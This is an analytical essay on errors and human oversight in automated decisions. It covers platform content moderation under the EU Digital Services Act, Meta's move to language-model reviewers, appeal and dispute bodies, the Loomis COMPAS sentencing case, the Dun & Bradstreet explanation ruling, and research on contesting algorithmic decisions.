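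Error rates are the least comparable figures. YouTube reported an accuracy of almost 99% for user content with a recall of 0.15%, which is close to what a program that never flags anything would score. Recall also depends on each company's own estimate of how many forbidden posts its software missed. TikTok found 97.6% of its automated decisions correct on later checks. If that rate held for all of its automated removals in those six months, about 2.5 million were wrong. Worldwide, it reinstated 8.4 million of the 175 million videos it removed in the last quarter of 2025, or nearly 5%, according to Business Cafe's *TikTok releases Q4 2025 Community Guidelines Enforcement Report*.

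Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) puts wrong removals at less than 0.1% of all content, while Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) gives a precision of about 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram, which means that roughly one removal in 11 or 12 was a mistake. Both reports can be right because Meta removes less than 1% of posts. The precision figures are more relevant to a user whose post was removed.

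TikTok had 6,354 moderators for the EU in the first half of 2024 and 3,738 two years later. Social Media Today reports that Meta's EU total fell from about 7,700 in March 2026 to about 5,900 in its next report. Small languages have very few moderators. Euronews (2024) found that TikTok had six for Estonian, eight for Croatian, who also covered Serbian, and none dedicated to Maltese or Irish.

The largest platforms must also report the accuracy of their automated systems for each official EU language. In the reports that Trujillo and colleagues examined, only Facebook and Instagram covered all 24 languages. X covered seven, and TikTok, Snapchat and YouTube gave figures by country instead. TikTok therefore gave no figure for how accurately its software handles Maltese, and it has no moderator dedicated to that language.

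### Fewer reviewers in 2020

In March 2020, platforms sent many moderators home because of the pandemic, and they often could not review sensitive material there. YouTube let its software remove more videos without a human check. YouTube removed 11.4 million videos in the second quarter, up from about 6 million in the first. Appeals roughly doubled to about 325,000, and YouTube restored about half of the appealed videos, up from a quarter.

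Facebook, by contrast, acted on too few posts where it relied on human reviewers. In the second quarter of 2020, it acted on 911,000 posts about suicide and self-injury, down from 1.7 million, because fewer reviewers were available. Losing reviewers can therefore lead to too many removals or too few, depending on whether the software acts alone or waits for a person. Classifiers were much weaker in 2020 than they are now, so these numbers do not predict what happens when a platform cuts its staff today.

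### Meta's change of course

In January 2025 Meta estimated that one or two in every ten of its removals might have been mistakes. It announced that it would focus its automated systems on illegal and severe violations, wait for a user's report before acting on many lesser ones, and require more confidence before removing a post. As might be expected from a higher threshold, the first quarterly report afterwards showed fewer removals and slightly more bullying, harassment and violent content, according to Mediafax's *Inteligență artificială în locul oamenilor*.

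Meta then began to replace reviewers with large language models. According to The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast*, which summarises a Financial Times report, these models took over about half of human review requests in 2025, and Meta planned to raise that share above 90% for some kinds of content by the end of 2026. The newspaper reported that Meta expects to save billions of dollars a year, but Meta says the reason for the change is quality.

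A language model can judge a post's wording against a written policy, whereas an older classifier needs newly labeled examples when the rules change. This gives policy staff more direct influence over millions of decisions, but one badly worded sentence in the instructions can cause the same mistake across many posts.

Meta (2026) reported in March that its newer systems found twice as much adult sexual solicitation as its review teams and made over 60% fewer mistakes. The newer systems work in languages spoken by 98% of people online, while the older ones covered about 80 languages. People will still make the riskiest decisions, such as those on appeals against disabled accounts and reports to the police. Meta also credits language models with reducing the prevalence of nudity and sexual activity on Facebook from 0.10–0.11% in late 2025 to 0.07–0.08% by mid-2026.

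Across content types, the advantage is smaller. In Meta's latest tests, its models made 13% fewer mistakes than people on average and found 10% more violations, according to Dupré (2026) in *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken*. In the example of a million posts, the reviewers made 2,930 mistakes on the flagged posts, and 13% fewer would be about 2,550. That is a real improvement, but an average can hide worse results in some languages. Meta's statement does not include results by language or how long the human reviewers had for each post. The models may beat hurried reviewers but lose to careful ones.

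According to The Decoder, the models learn from past decisions by human reviewers. If a test also uses such decisions as the right answers, it will miss any error that the reviewers and the model share.

Meta employees described a much worse situation to the Guardian in November 2026, with "skeleton teams" and software that misses nuance, particularly outside English, and removes posts it shouldn't. *Meta insiders warn AI moderation push risks sweeping political consequences* (2026) also reports that the monitoring group Repro Uncensored recorded 210 account takedowns on Meta's platforms in 2025 and 657 in the first half of 2026. The group counts only cases that come to its attention, so part of the rise may reflect more reporting. The employees see errors that don't show up in averages, but they can't say how common the errors are, and some have colleagues who lost their jobs, which may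 influence their views.

Meta's precision was 91% to 92% in mid-2026, higher than the 80% to 90% implied by its January 2025 estimate. But the company may have measured the two differently, and much of the gain could come from the higher thresholds. In late 2025, before the wider rollout, a bug briefly more than doubled the number of wrong removals.

### Whether more reviewers would help

With enough time, a reviewer who knows the language and the local politics can recognise a joke or a quotation that software misses, and can look at an account's history before closing it. Wagner's figure of a few seconds per item comes from the 2010s, but platforms are still under pressure to review quickly. At ten seconds each, the 29,300 flagged posts in the example take 81 hours to review instead of 490, which saves money for a platform that pays reviewers by the hour.

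Meta counts hundreds of billions of posts and other items a quarter on Facebook and Instagram. Even at 100 billion, with the classifier from the example, giving every flag a full minute would take close to 100,000 full-time reviewers. A better classifier would reduce that number a lot, though reviewers would then see mostly genuine violations.

Moderation also harms the people who do it. Former moderators in Kenya, whom Meta employed through contractors, described post-traumatic stress disorder after watching extremely violent and explicit material for $1.50 an hour, according to Știrile ProTV's *Avertisment din interiorul Meta*. In 2020 Facebook agreed to pay $52 million to settle a claim by American moderators over similar injuries. Moving repetitive reviews of graphic content to software, as Meta plans, is therefore a benefit in itself if the software is about as accurate. The case for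 automation is much weaker for political speech or satire, which is rarely traumatic to read and is harder to judge.

Longer reviews of fewer posts seem a better use of the same staff. The 490 hours would allow ten minutes on each of 2,930 flagged posts, a tenth of the total. A platform could reserve these reviews for posts that many people have seen, disputed news and political speech, and any removal that would close someone's account. Software would still have to pick most of these cases, so Clyde's objection about who controls the queue would remain.

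Random checks avoid that problem because nobody selects the cases. If qualified reviewers spent ten minutes on each of 1,000 randomly chosen removals in each of the EU's 24 official languages, the work would take 4,000 hours, or about eight people for three months. If the error rate were near 9%, the estimate for each language would be accurate to within about two percentage points. A regulator could then see whether Maltese users lose more permitted posts than German ones. Finding forbidden posts that the software left up would need a separate, much larger sample, because so few posts break the rules.

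## Appealing a platform's decision

Regulators can use random checks to learn how often a platform makes mistakes, but a user whose post has been removed wants it restored. In December 2025 a photographer in Czechia challenged Facebook's removal of an artistic nude. The picture complied with Meta's rules because a blur hid both nipples. Appeals Centre Europe, an independent dispute body, sided with the photographer, and Meta restored the picture in March 2026, according to the body's annual *Transparency Report* (2026).

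An EU user in this position can complain to the platform, go to a dispute body, report the platform to a national regulator or sue. Under the adopted text of the Digital Services Act (Council of the EU, 2022), users can go to a dispute body without first complaining to the platform, and can go to court at any stage.

### Complaining to the platform

Article 20 of the Act requires platforms, except small ones, to accept complaints electronically and free of charge for at least six months after a decision. Users can complain about removed or demoted posts, suspended accounts and lost advertising income. Someone who reported a post can also complain if the platform leaves it up. If the complaint shows that the decision was wrong, the platform must reverse it without undue delay. Either way, the platform must explain its answer and tell the user about dispute-settlement bodies.

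Article 20(6), the Act's main rule on human oversight, requires platforms to decide complaints "under the supervision of appropriately qualified staff" and not solely by automated means. "Supervision" could mean that a person decides every complaint, or that a person oversees software that decides thousands. If a language model drafts an answer to each complaint and a moderator approves one every 12 seconds, the platform could argue that a person took part in every decision. A court that followed the reasoning on token involvement under Article 22 of the GDPR would probably disagree.

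The phrase "appropriately qualified" is just as open to interpretation. The Act does not specify whether the reviewer must speak the language of the post, know the local politics or have legal training. It also does not require the reviewer to be someone other than the person who made the first decision, or set a minimum time per complaint.

*Platforms on the hook?* (Vargas Penagos, 2025), a legal study of human involvement in moderation, describes two readings of the article. Ortolani thinks it allows anything from qualified moderators to a body that works much like a court. Rachel Griffin and Erik Stallman think it requires knowledgeable staff to oversee the whole system and improve the software, which a large number of reviewers working through a queue would not achieve. Vargas Penagos expects more of platforms with greater resources, and wants reviewers to be able to reverse biased decisions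 and spot patterns in them.

Other EU laws are more specific. The 2019 copyright directive makes decisions to block or remove uploads subject to human review. Under the European Media Freedom Act, a very large platform must give a news outlet its reasons before it suspends the outlet's account or restricts its posts, whereas ordinary users get reasons only once the restriction applies. The outlet then has 24 hours to respond, or less in a crisis, and any later complaint gets priority. Speed matters because news is "a perishable commodity", as the European Court of Human Rights put it in 1991.

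A reviewer also needs new information to consider. According to preliminary findings by the European Commission, people who appealed on Facebook and Instagram could not explain why they thought the decision was wrong. A user who had quoted a slur to condemn it, for example, could not say so. The Brussels Times' *EU forces Meta to streamline challenges to Facebook and Instagram moderation* reports that Meta must now add a text box and let users attach up to three files. The Commission made this commitment binding on 30 November 2026 and gave Meta four months to comply.

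Complaints may be becoming less useful to users who want a post taken down. *Rights Without Reach* (2025) describes tests of five large platforms between April 2024 and July 2025 by HateAid, a German organisation that supports victims of online abuse. In these tests, 24% of internal complaints succeeded in 2024 but only 7.2% in 2025, according to *Enforcement of the Digital Services Act (DSA)* (Arimont, 2026), a question to the Commission from a member of the European Parliament. HateAid chose which posts to report, and the mix may have changed between the two years, so the fall does not prove that reviewers got worse. Arimont also asked how the Commission checks compliance with Article 20(6). Outsiders can't check this because they don't see who or what answers a complaint.

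### Independent dispute bodies

Under Article 21, a user can get a second opinion from outside the company. Each country's regulator for the Act, the Digital Services Coordinator, certifies dispute bodies based there for up to five years at a time. A body must show that it has relevant expertise and is independent of platforms and users, including financially. It may not pay its members according to who wins. It normally has 90 days to decide, or up to 180 in highly complex disputes.

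The body's decision does not bind either side. Platforms must engage with the body "in good faith" but may reject the result. Lawmakers chose this because they feared that binding decisions would put private organisations in the place of courts (Sullivan, Shipp and Badiei, 2026, *The Overlooked Issue Undercutting EU’s Out-of-Court Dispute System*).

A platform that loses must pay the body's fees and the user's reasonable expenses, but a losing user does not have to repay the platform unless they clearly acted in bad faith. The Act lets bodies charge users a nominal fee, but in September 2026 none of the eleven certified bodies did so, and platforms paid whether they won or lost. Appeals Centre Europe had announced a €5 fee but never charged it. Hungary's body charged about €10 until its regulator abolished the fee in March 2026.

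Sullivan and colleagues see this as a serious flaw. In a laboratory game in 2018 and 2019, Lenka Fiala and Martin Husovec found that platforms made more accurate decisions when users had access to an outside dispute body. But in the game the body's decisions were binding, and users paid a fee that they got back only if they won. With a €10 fee, a user with a 60% chance of winning would expect to lose €4 and one with a 10% chance would expect to lose €9, so the fee mostly discourages weak complaints. When users can choose any body, however, bodies that charge a fee lose cases to those that don't, and Sullivan and colleagues argue that the system now rewards quantity over quality.

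Sullivan and colleagues write from the perspective of an industry partnership whose members pay for the disputes. Charging users a fee would also deter some people who have good cases but little money, and the Act already limits what dispute bodies may charge platforms to the bodies' own costs. Nobody has yet tested whether free access leads to worse decisions, and Sullivan and colleagues call for that research.

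### How often users win

The Act led platforms to reverse nearly 50 million decisions in its first two years, according to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026). Almost all of these reversals came from platforms' own complaint systems. The dispute bodies handle far fewer cases. User Rights, a body in Berlin, received 8,749 in 2025 and found 4,281 of them inadmissible, according to *State of Play of DSA Dispute Settlement* by Eder, Russo and colleagues. Some of these researchers work for User Rights, and the others work for a company that sells moderation software.

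| Cases | Period | Decided against the platform |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Internal complaints to platforms (European Commission) | First two years of the Act | 30% of 165 million |
| Dispute bodies, on Facebook, Instagram and TikTok (European Commission) | First half of 2025 | 52% of closed cases |
| Appeals Centre Europe, where it saw the content | April 2025 to March 2026 | 59% of 2,907 |
| Appeals Centre Europe, all decisions | April 2025 to March 2026 | 88% of 10,285 |
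| User Rights, after a substantive legal review | 2025 | 72.1% |
| User Rights, all concluded cases | 2025 | 84.4% |

The gap between 59% and 88% comes from default decisions. When a platform does not send the disputed content within 30 days, Appeals Centre Europe may decide for the user without examining the case. It did so 7,378 times, mostly over suspended accounts. Meta supplied the content in fewer than 100 of more than 4,600 eligible suspension disputes. Platforms sometimes say they cannot find the content, or send only the text of the user's profile. User Rights has the same problem. Of its decisions on restricted content that the platform should have supplied, 66% were based on missing information, and nearly all of these favoured the user.

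A default decision formally favours the user, but it contains no finding about the post that could persuade the platform to reverse its decision. Appeals Centre Europe reviewed the content and found the platform wrong in only 17% of its decisions.

Compliance varies widely between companies. User Rights counted how often platforms ended up treating content as it had recommended, including cases in which it agreed with the platform's original decision. This happened in close to 90% of cases at TikTok and about 13% at Meta. Users got what they had asked for in 69% of cases at TikTok and in fewer than 7% at Meta. Appeals Centre Europe cannot give comparable figures, because platforms do not consistently tell it what they did.

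Some disputes end early because the platform reverses its decision after reading the user's explanation. This happened in 35.8% of User Rights' completed cases, but in only about 2% at one platform. These early reversals may be the most useful thing the bodies do, since the user gets a result without needing a ruling, which the platform could ignore.

### Why these figures do not measure error

None of the percentages shows how often platforms are wrong, because users choose which decisions to challenge. Suppose a platform removes 1,000 posts, 50 of them by mistake. If 20 of the 50 wronged users complain, and so do 20 of the other 950, a perfect reviewer will reverse half of the challenged decisions, although only 5% of the removals were wrong. If the platform then makes complaining easier and 180 of the 950 complain instead of 20, the reversal rate drops to 10%, even though the removals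 are no more accurate than before.

Many cases come from organisations that look for failures. Appeals Centre Europe disagreed with the platform in 70% of the disputes it reviewed about reported hate speech that had stayed online, and campaign groups had submitted many of them. Also, if a platform answered complaints well, only its hardest cases would reach the dispute bodies, so a high overturn rate would be possible even with good moderation.

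### Regulators and courts

A user can also report a platform to the Digital Services Coordinator in their own country, which can pass the report to the country where the platform has its EU base, often Ireland. The German coordinator received 3,321 submissions in 2025, according to heise online's *DSA Report*. Of these, 2,033 concerned possible breaches of the Act, and the coordinator forwarded 237 to Ireland. Regulators supervise how platforms apply the Act but don't decide appeals about individual posts, so this route suits someone who wants the platform to fix its complaint system.

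A court can issue a binding order, as the Amsterdam court did when Danny Mekić sued X for restricting his account. But a lawsuit costs far more than most posts are worth to their writers. Eder and colleagues point out that the reasons in a dispute body's decision can help a user judge whether to sue, though a default decision doesn't help with this.

The Commission has begun to examine whether these steps work together. The European Commission's *Study on out-of-court dispute settlement under Article 21 of the DSA*, an external study published in November 2026, found the system "operational and developing". It identified problems with fees, compliance, the exchange of case files, which decisions users can challenge, and what platforms tell users about the dispute settlement bodies. The Brussels Times' *EU seeks public input on key digital law amid mixed outcomes* (2026) reports that the Commission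 aims to finish a wider evaluation of the Act by November 2027.

### Meta's Oversight Board

Meta set up its Oversight Board voluntarily, and the Board began taking cases in 2020, before the Act existed. Its decisions on individual posts bind Meta unless carrying them out would break the law. Meta has undertaken to respond to the Board's broader recommendations but need not follow them. Users anywhere in the world can appeal to the Board after they have exhausted Meta's own process, and Meta can also refer cases.

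The Board chooses which appeals it hears. In 2022 it received nearly 1.3 million and published about a dozen full decisions. So few users can count on it for help that its influence depends mainly on whether Meta applies its reasoning to other posts. An Article 21 body, by contrast, offers a non-binding decision to anyone whose case falls within its scope.

One of the cases Meta referred was the Pakistani parliament speech on which two of its reviewers had disagreed. By then the video had about 20,000 shares and 40,000 reactions.

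An ordinary user's complaint gets far less attention than this. If reviewers are evenly split on a borderline post, a new reviewer will reverse the first decision about half the time, whichever decision was right. Adding reviewers or writing a rule that explains how to treat figures of speech and news reports can make the outcome depend less on luck, but both take time that platforms mostly reserve for posts with large audiences.

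### Appeals in the United States

American law gives users no general right to appeal a platform's decision. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996 protects platforms from most lawsuits over what users post, and from lawsuits over good-faith decisions to remove material they consider objectionable. The First Amendment doesn't help users either, because it restricts the government, not private companies. Large platforms offer appeals mostly by choice.

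A 2021 Texas law required platforms with more than 50 million monthly users in the United States to explain each removal, let the user appeal and normally decide the appeal within 14 working days. It did not require a person to decide the appeal. A federal judge blocked it in December 2021, but an appeals court later upheld the law. Another appeals court found a similar Florida duty to explain removals too burdensome.

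In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court threw out the appeals rulings on both laws because neither court had examined the full range of situations in which the laws would apply. The majority also wrote that a platform engages in protected expression when it selects and arranges posts in a feed. This reasoning counts heavily against the part of the Texas law that restricted what platforms could remove, but the test for the complaint rules is whether the duty to explain places too great a burden on the platform's expression. The Court did not answer that question, and in November 2024 the appeals court sent the Texas case back to the trial judge.

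Federal law has since given users a stronger right to have some content removed than to have content restored. The Take It Down Act of 2025 covers intimate images published without the consent of the person shown, including AI-generated ones. Since May 2026, platforms have had to remove such an image within 48 hours of a valid request and make reasonable efforts to remove known identical copies.

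The Act does not require the platform to notify an uploader, hear their side or consider an appeal, even if the accusation is wrong, and it protects a platform that removes a lawful image in good faith. A platform that ignores a valid request risks action by the Federal Trade Commission, so removal is the safer choice in a doubtful case. American copyright law, which predates the Act, is more balanced because an uploader can send a counter-notice. The platform then generally has to restore the material within 10 to 14 working days unless the copyright holder sues.

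The short deadline is well justified because an intimate image can spread widely in two days and the victim cannot undo that. But a platform can remove an image quickly and still review the decision later. An uploader in the EU could lodge an Article 20 complaint about the removal, and the platform would not have to restore the image while it considered the complaint.

### Appeals and systemic errors

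In the example of a million posts, the classifier wrongly flagged 19,800 permitted ones. If the platform removed them all and 2% of the affected users appealed, appeals would correct at most 396 mistakes and leave at least 19,404 in place. The 2% assumption is reasonable, since YouTube received appeals against about 3% of the videos it removed in the second quarter of 2020.

The platform could achieve as much if its classifier wrongly flagged 1.96% of permitted posts instead of 2%. That change would also help people who did not know they could complain or did not have the time.

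In *Content Moderation as Systems Thinking* (2022), the legal scholar Evelyn Douek objects to the common picture of moderation as a long series of small court cases. Douek argues that errors mostly result from earlier choices about rules, software, thresholds and staff, and that reviewing posts one at a time leaves those choices unchanged and can make a company look more accountable than it is. Douek wants regulators to focus on how companies organise moderation, for example by requiring them to publish plans and submit to checks on whether they follow them.

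The figures support Douek on the number of corrections, but appeals also produce information. Almost all the appeals over the Colombian cartoon in Meta's store of banned images succeeded, which showed that something was wrong before the Oversight Board took up the case. Article 20 requires a platform to reverse the decision that a user complains about, but does not expressly require it to look for similar ones. Griffin and Stallman's reading of the human oversight rule would partly fill this gap.

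Organisations have started to use individual disputes in the same way. Three groups that monitor hate speech sent Appeals Centre Europe disputes about posts that platforms had left up. It could review the posts in more than 1,000 of these disputes, and it disagreed with the platform in 68% of them. One group, digiQ, concentrated on Slovakia, where the figure was 84%. Most of digiQ's cases involved posts in Slovak that automated filters had missed or that the platforms had never assessed. The groups chose the posts, so the percentages are not error rates, but they suggest where the software is weak. Appeals Centre Europe passed examples to the European Commission and national regulators for a report on systemic risks. It knows of only a handful of cases in which a platform carried out its decision.

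People who see appeals as a right answer Douek differently. They think the point of an appeal is to let a person have their own case heard, whatever this does to the total number of errors. Few people would abolish criminal appeals just because better police work prevents more wrongful convictions. Hughes (2026), in *The DSA’s Sleeping Giant is Waking Up*, calls the right to independent review "revolutionary", though as head of Appeals Centre Europe he has an interest in its success. Vargas Penagos gives the idea a firmer legal basis. The European Court of Human Rights treats procedural safeguards as part of the protection of free expression, so a state or company cannot make up for denying someone a hearing by being accurate on average.

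Careful hearings would not take much of a platform's staff time either. If 2% of the users whose posts did break the rules also complained, the platform in the example would receive 586 complaints. Spending ten minutes on each would take about 98 hours, a fifth of the time needed to give every flagged post one minute. A platform could do this and still work on its classifier.

The argument from rights is weaker where people are entitled to a hearing but rarely get one. Appeals Centre Europe received more than 5,000 account suspension disputes that were eligible for independent review. By the end of March 2026, it had been able to examine the content in fewer than 150 of them.

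## What a person must be told in order to challenge a decision

A dispute body can do little about a suspended account if the platform never sends it the content. People who challenge automated decisions on their own often have even less information. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), decided by the Court of Justice of the European Union, a mobile phone company had refused a woman, identified as CK, a contract costing €10 a month. The credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had automatically assessed her as not creditworthy enough.

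CK needed four things to challenge the refusal: notice that software was involved, the reasons for the outcome, the data and method behind it, and someone with the power to change the decision. Without the notice, she would not have known whom to ask. She needed the data and method as well as the reasons because a reason such as "poor credit" may rest on an old address or a bad formula.

A person can get some of this information without the rest. CK had notice of the refusal and a reason for it, but when she asked how the agency had reached its result, it said only that it had given certain social and demographic data equal weight. The score it sent her showed very good credit, which made the refusal harder to understand. EU users whose posts a platform removes get notice and reasons, but not the classifier's score. Litigants in English courts may not get notice, because judges have no general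 duty to disclose that they used AI.

### The score that Eric Loomis could not examine

*State v. Loomis* was mainly about the method behind a risk score. In 2013 prosecutors in La Crosse, Wisconsin, accused Eric Loomis of driving the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied it, but pleaded guilty to fleeing a police officer and did not contest a charge of using a car without its owner's consent. Officials' report to the sentencing judge included a COMPAS assessment, which rated Loomis a high risk for offending before trial, reoffending in general and violent reoffending. The judge mentioned the assessment among the reasons for refusing probation and sentenced him to six years in prison, followed by five years of supervision.

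Loomis asked for a new sentencing hearing. Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, treated the weights in its formula as a trade secret, so he could not check whether the score was accurate. He also argued that a score based on data about groups denied him an individual sentence, and that the formula should not take gender into account.

In July 2016 the Supreme Court of Wisconsin unanimously rejected Loomis's appeal. Its opinion, which FindLaw reproduces, relied partly on the COMPAS report's list of the questions and answers behind the score. Loomis could look for mistakes in that list because he had supplied many of the answers himself and the rest came from public records. But he couldn't find out how much each answer counted, so he could not have shown that a mistake mattered.

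The court did limit how judges may use the score. They may not use it to decide whether someone goes to prison or for how long. Justice Ann Walsh Bradley called it "a poor fit" for that purpose, according to Today's General Counsel's *Algorithms Can Be Used In Sentencing*. Judges may use it to steer low-risk offenders away from prison, to set the terms of probation, and to help decide whether someone can safely live in the community under supervision. Even then the score may not determine the sentence, and the judge must name other factors that independently support it. The court let the sentence stand because the trial judge had done this, according to *Wisconsin vs. Loomis*, a summary by equivant, the firm that now sells COMPAS.

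This rule is hard to enforce. If a judge was inclined towards five years and a high score raised the sentence to six, the judge could still truthfully cite the criminal record and the seriousness of the offence as independent reasons, and an appeal court could not tell that the score had added a year. Research on miscalculated sentencing guidelines and rigged dice suggests that the judge may not notice the score's effect either.

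The court also ordered that any sentencing report with a COMPAS score carry five warnings:

- the company has refused to disclose how it weighs the factors or calculates the score;
- the score can identify groups of high-risk offenders, but not a particular high-risk individual;
- some studies have questioned whether COMPAS rates too many minority offenders as high-risk;
- COMPAS compares defendants with a national sample, and nobody has validated it for Wisconsin's population;
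- its developers designed it for decisions about treatment, supervision and parole, not for sentencing.

Justice Abrahamson, concurring in *State v. Eric L. Loomis*, wanted judges to put their reasoning about the COMPAS score on the record. She also complained that the justices themselves had struggled to understand how COMPAS worked.

Freeman argued in *Algorithmic Injustice* (2016) that the court had failed to protect defendants' right to due process. The warnings are a weak substitute for access to the formula. A judge who reads them learns that the score may be too high for a Black defendant, but not by how much, so one judge may ignore the score while another takes it at face value. The warnings are also written for the judge, whereas Loomis needed information he could use in his own argument. Access might not have changed his sentence, since the judge had other grounds for it, but it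 would have let outside experts check the formula on behalf of everyone else it scores.

Loomis took the case to the US Supreme Court, which asked the federal government for its view, according to SCOTUSblog's *Loomis v. Wisconsin*. In June 2017 the Court declined to hear it.

### Access to the program

Some later courts have required more disclosure. In *State v. Walls* (2017), the Kansas Court of Appeals ruled that a man on probation should have been able to see the questions and answers in his risk assessment, not just a summary, because the judge had relied on it to set the conditions. In 2021 a federal judge in New York ordered Northpointe to give some of the data behind COMPAS, on condition of confidentiality, to an expert working for prisoners who were challenging parole decisions.

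Defendants have fought harder for access to the source code of DNA software. TrueAllele, a commercial program, estimates how strongly a mixed DNA sample points to a suspect. A California appeals court protected its code as a trade secret in 2015. In *State v. Pickett* (2021), a New Jersey appeals court ordered prosecutors to let the defence examine the code under a confidentiality order. The developer had objected that reading its 170,000 lines would take one person about eight and a half years.

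The objection is partly right, since tests on samples of known origin reveal more about a program's error rate than reading its code does. But reading the code can uncover faults that such tests miss. In a federal case in New York, Judge Valerie Caproni ordered the city's laboratory to let the defence examine its own DNA program. An expert found that the program dropped some data from its calculations, which its users might not have noticed.

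### A rule for machine evidence

Caproni now sits on the committee that drafts evidence rules for the US federal courts. The committee wants to close a gap in those rules (Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules, 2026). Rule 702 allows experts to testify only on the basis of reliable methods, but it may not apply when a party presents the output of software, such as a face-recognition program, through a witness who merely "pressed the button" and has no idea how the software works.

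In August 2025 the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules published a proposed Rule 707, which would hold machine-generated evidence to the same standard as expert testimony when no expert presents it. The committee held two hearings and received more than 70 written comments. Some commenters thought the term "machine-generated" was too broad. The American Association for Justice, which represents trial lawyers, feared that routine location data and surveillance footage would have to meet the higher standard, according to National Law Review's *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*. Others feared that only wealthy litigants could afford the experts.

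The committee rewrote the rule in May 2026. The new draft covers only evidence from artificial intelligence and normally requires an expert to explain how the system reliably produced it. The party offering the evidence must also give the other side reasonable notice. Under a note to the draft, judges should consider whether the other side has access to the system, for instance through a research licence, and has received the kind of information a human expert would have to disclose. If nobody can explain how a system reached its result, the judge should usually find the result unreliable, unless an expert can show through tests that the system rarely makes mistakes.

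This would give a challenger notice and much of the method, but it may never become law. The committee decided to consult technical experts before asking for more public comments. At its October meeting, panellists struggled to distinguish AI-generated conclusions from the output of ordinary software, according to Baker Botts' *Existing Rules, Emerging Changes* (2026). Overley's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* (2026) reported that by November officials were moving towards shelving the committee's AI project. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) had already estimated that no version could take effect for more than three years.

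The rule would not have helped Loomis even in federal court, because the federal rules of evidence do not apply to sentencing or bail hearings.

An Ontario committee has proposed that parties who use AI-generated evidence in civil cases disclose which system they used, its training methods and the prompts, according to Legal 500's *New Civil Procedure Rules For AI-Generated Evidence Arriving Soon* (2026). As of mid-November the proposal was awaiting the attorney general's approval.

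### What the credit agency had to explain

CK relied on Article 15 of the GDPR, which entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in a solely automated decision. An Austrian court ruled in October 2019 that Dun & Bradstreet had not given her enough information. But the city of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing the ruling, thought the company had complied, so CK sued again.

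The new court asked an expert what information she needed. The expert said she needed her personal data, the mathematical formula, the value it assigned to her for each factor, and the ranges within which different data received the same value. To check whether the company was telling the truth, she would also need a list of the scores the same formula had produced in the six months before and after hers.

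The Court of Justice, to which the Austrian court had referred the case, took a different approach in February 2025. It held that people have a right to an explanation of both the mechanism and the result. A complex formula alone does not satisfy that right, because most people could not understand one, and neither does a detailed description of every step. The company must explain the procedure and principles it actually applied, clearly enough for the person to understand which of their data it used. The judges suggested that it might be enough to tell CK how far different personal data would have changed the result. Dun & Bradstreet also had to explain any difference between the score it had sent her and the one that led to the refusal.

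The company had argued that its method was a trade secret, and Austrian law generally denied access in such cases. The Court held that a country cannot decide on access in advance for every case. A company that claims secrecy must show the material to the regulator or court, which then decides how much the person may see. CK may therefore never see the formula, but someone independent of the company can inspect it. In Wisconsin, neither the trial judge nor the state's Supreme Court had seen the weights.

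The ruling does not cover criminal courts. It came more than five years after CK won her first case, which was over a contract worth €10 a month, and few people would pursue such a dispute for that long.

### Article 86 of the AI Act

Article 86 of the EU AI Act extends the right to an explanation to cover decisions that people make with a machine's help. It applies when a deployer bases a decision on the output of a high-risk system listed in Annex III, and the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The person can ask for a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. Agent Liability EU's *EU AI Act Article 86* notes that they must ask the deployer, not the provider.

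A defendant could use Article 86 to ask how a risk score had affected a sentence. But the article doesn't mention weights or training data, so the defendant might be given reasons without being told how the score was calculated. EU or national law can also restrict the right, which may matter a lot in criminal cases. Article 86 doesn't cover content moderation, which is outside Annex III, or road traffic systems, which are in the annex but fall under critical infrastructure, a category the article expressly excludes. Where other EU law already provides the same right, as the GDPR does for CK, that law applies instead.

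Under the amended timetable in Article 113 of the EU AI Act, Article 86 has applied since 2 August 2026, but the rules that classify Annex III systems as high-risk do not apply until 2 December 2027. A person could argue that a system's listing in Annex III is enough for the right in Article 86 to apply, but the right probably has no practical effect before the classification rules apply.

### Evidence that the decision was wrong

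A person can understand a decision without having grounds to overturn it. *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (Freiesleben, Meding and König, 2026) distinguishes recourse from contesting a decision. In recourse, a rejected loan applicant accepts the result and finds out what she must do differently, such as pay off another loan. To contest the decision, she has to show that it was wrong.

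A loan rejection can be wrong in two ways. The bank may reject someone who would have repaid, or its model may put her chance of repaying below the bank's cut-off when the true chance for people with her characteristics is above it. A rejection can be wrong in only the first way, because some people with a low chance of repaying do repay.

Most explanation methods reveal neither error. A counterfactual explanation, the kind the Court of Justice suggested for CK, gives a small change in a person's data that would have reversed the result. Suppose CK learns that she would have passed if she lived two streets away. She may reasonably object that she and an otherwise identical neighbour should get the same answer. If she is right, the model is wrong about one of them, but that could be the neighbour. Freiesleben and colleagues prove that such a conflict shows only that there is an error somewhere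 near the person's case. They find that two other common methods do no better.

They propose three kinds of evidence that could justify reversing a decision, one of which is a mistake in the data. In the Kentucky example, a single point for unverified means of support raised a woman from moderate to high risk. If a payslip removes that point, she can prove that the mistake mattered because the points table is public. Loomis could have corrected an answer, but he could not have worked out the new score. The researchers therefore recommend letting people test a model with different inputs. They would limit each person to a small set of inputs relevant to their case, since a company might worry that outsiders could reconstruct its model from enough outputs.

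A person can also challenge a decision with evidence the model never considered. If software flags a student's work as cheating, the student can produce early drafts and the document's version history. An explanation of the software would not provide this evidence. The student needs someone who will look at it and can withdraw the accusation.

The remaining kind comes from disagreement between equally good models. Suppose a bank trains 100 models in the same way, changing only details such as the random numbers used at the start. All perform about equally well overall, but 70 reject an applicant and 30 approve her. Whichever decision is correct, at least 30 of the models are wrong about her, so a model picked at random has at least a 30% chance of getting her case wrong.

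This argument is weaker than it looks for an applicant who has already been rejected. If rejection was correct, the bank's model got her case right and the 30 approving models got it wrong, so 30% is not the chance that her rejection was a mistake. The disagreement is a good reason for a person to review her file, but not enough by itself to give her the loan. She also can't produce this evidence, because only the bank can train the models.

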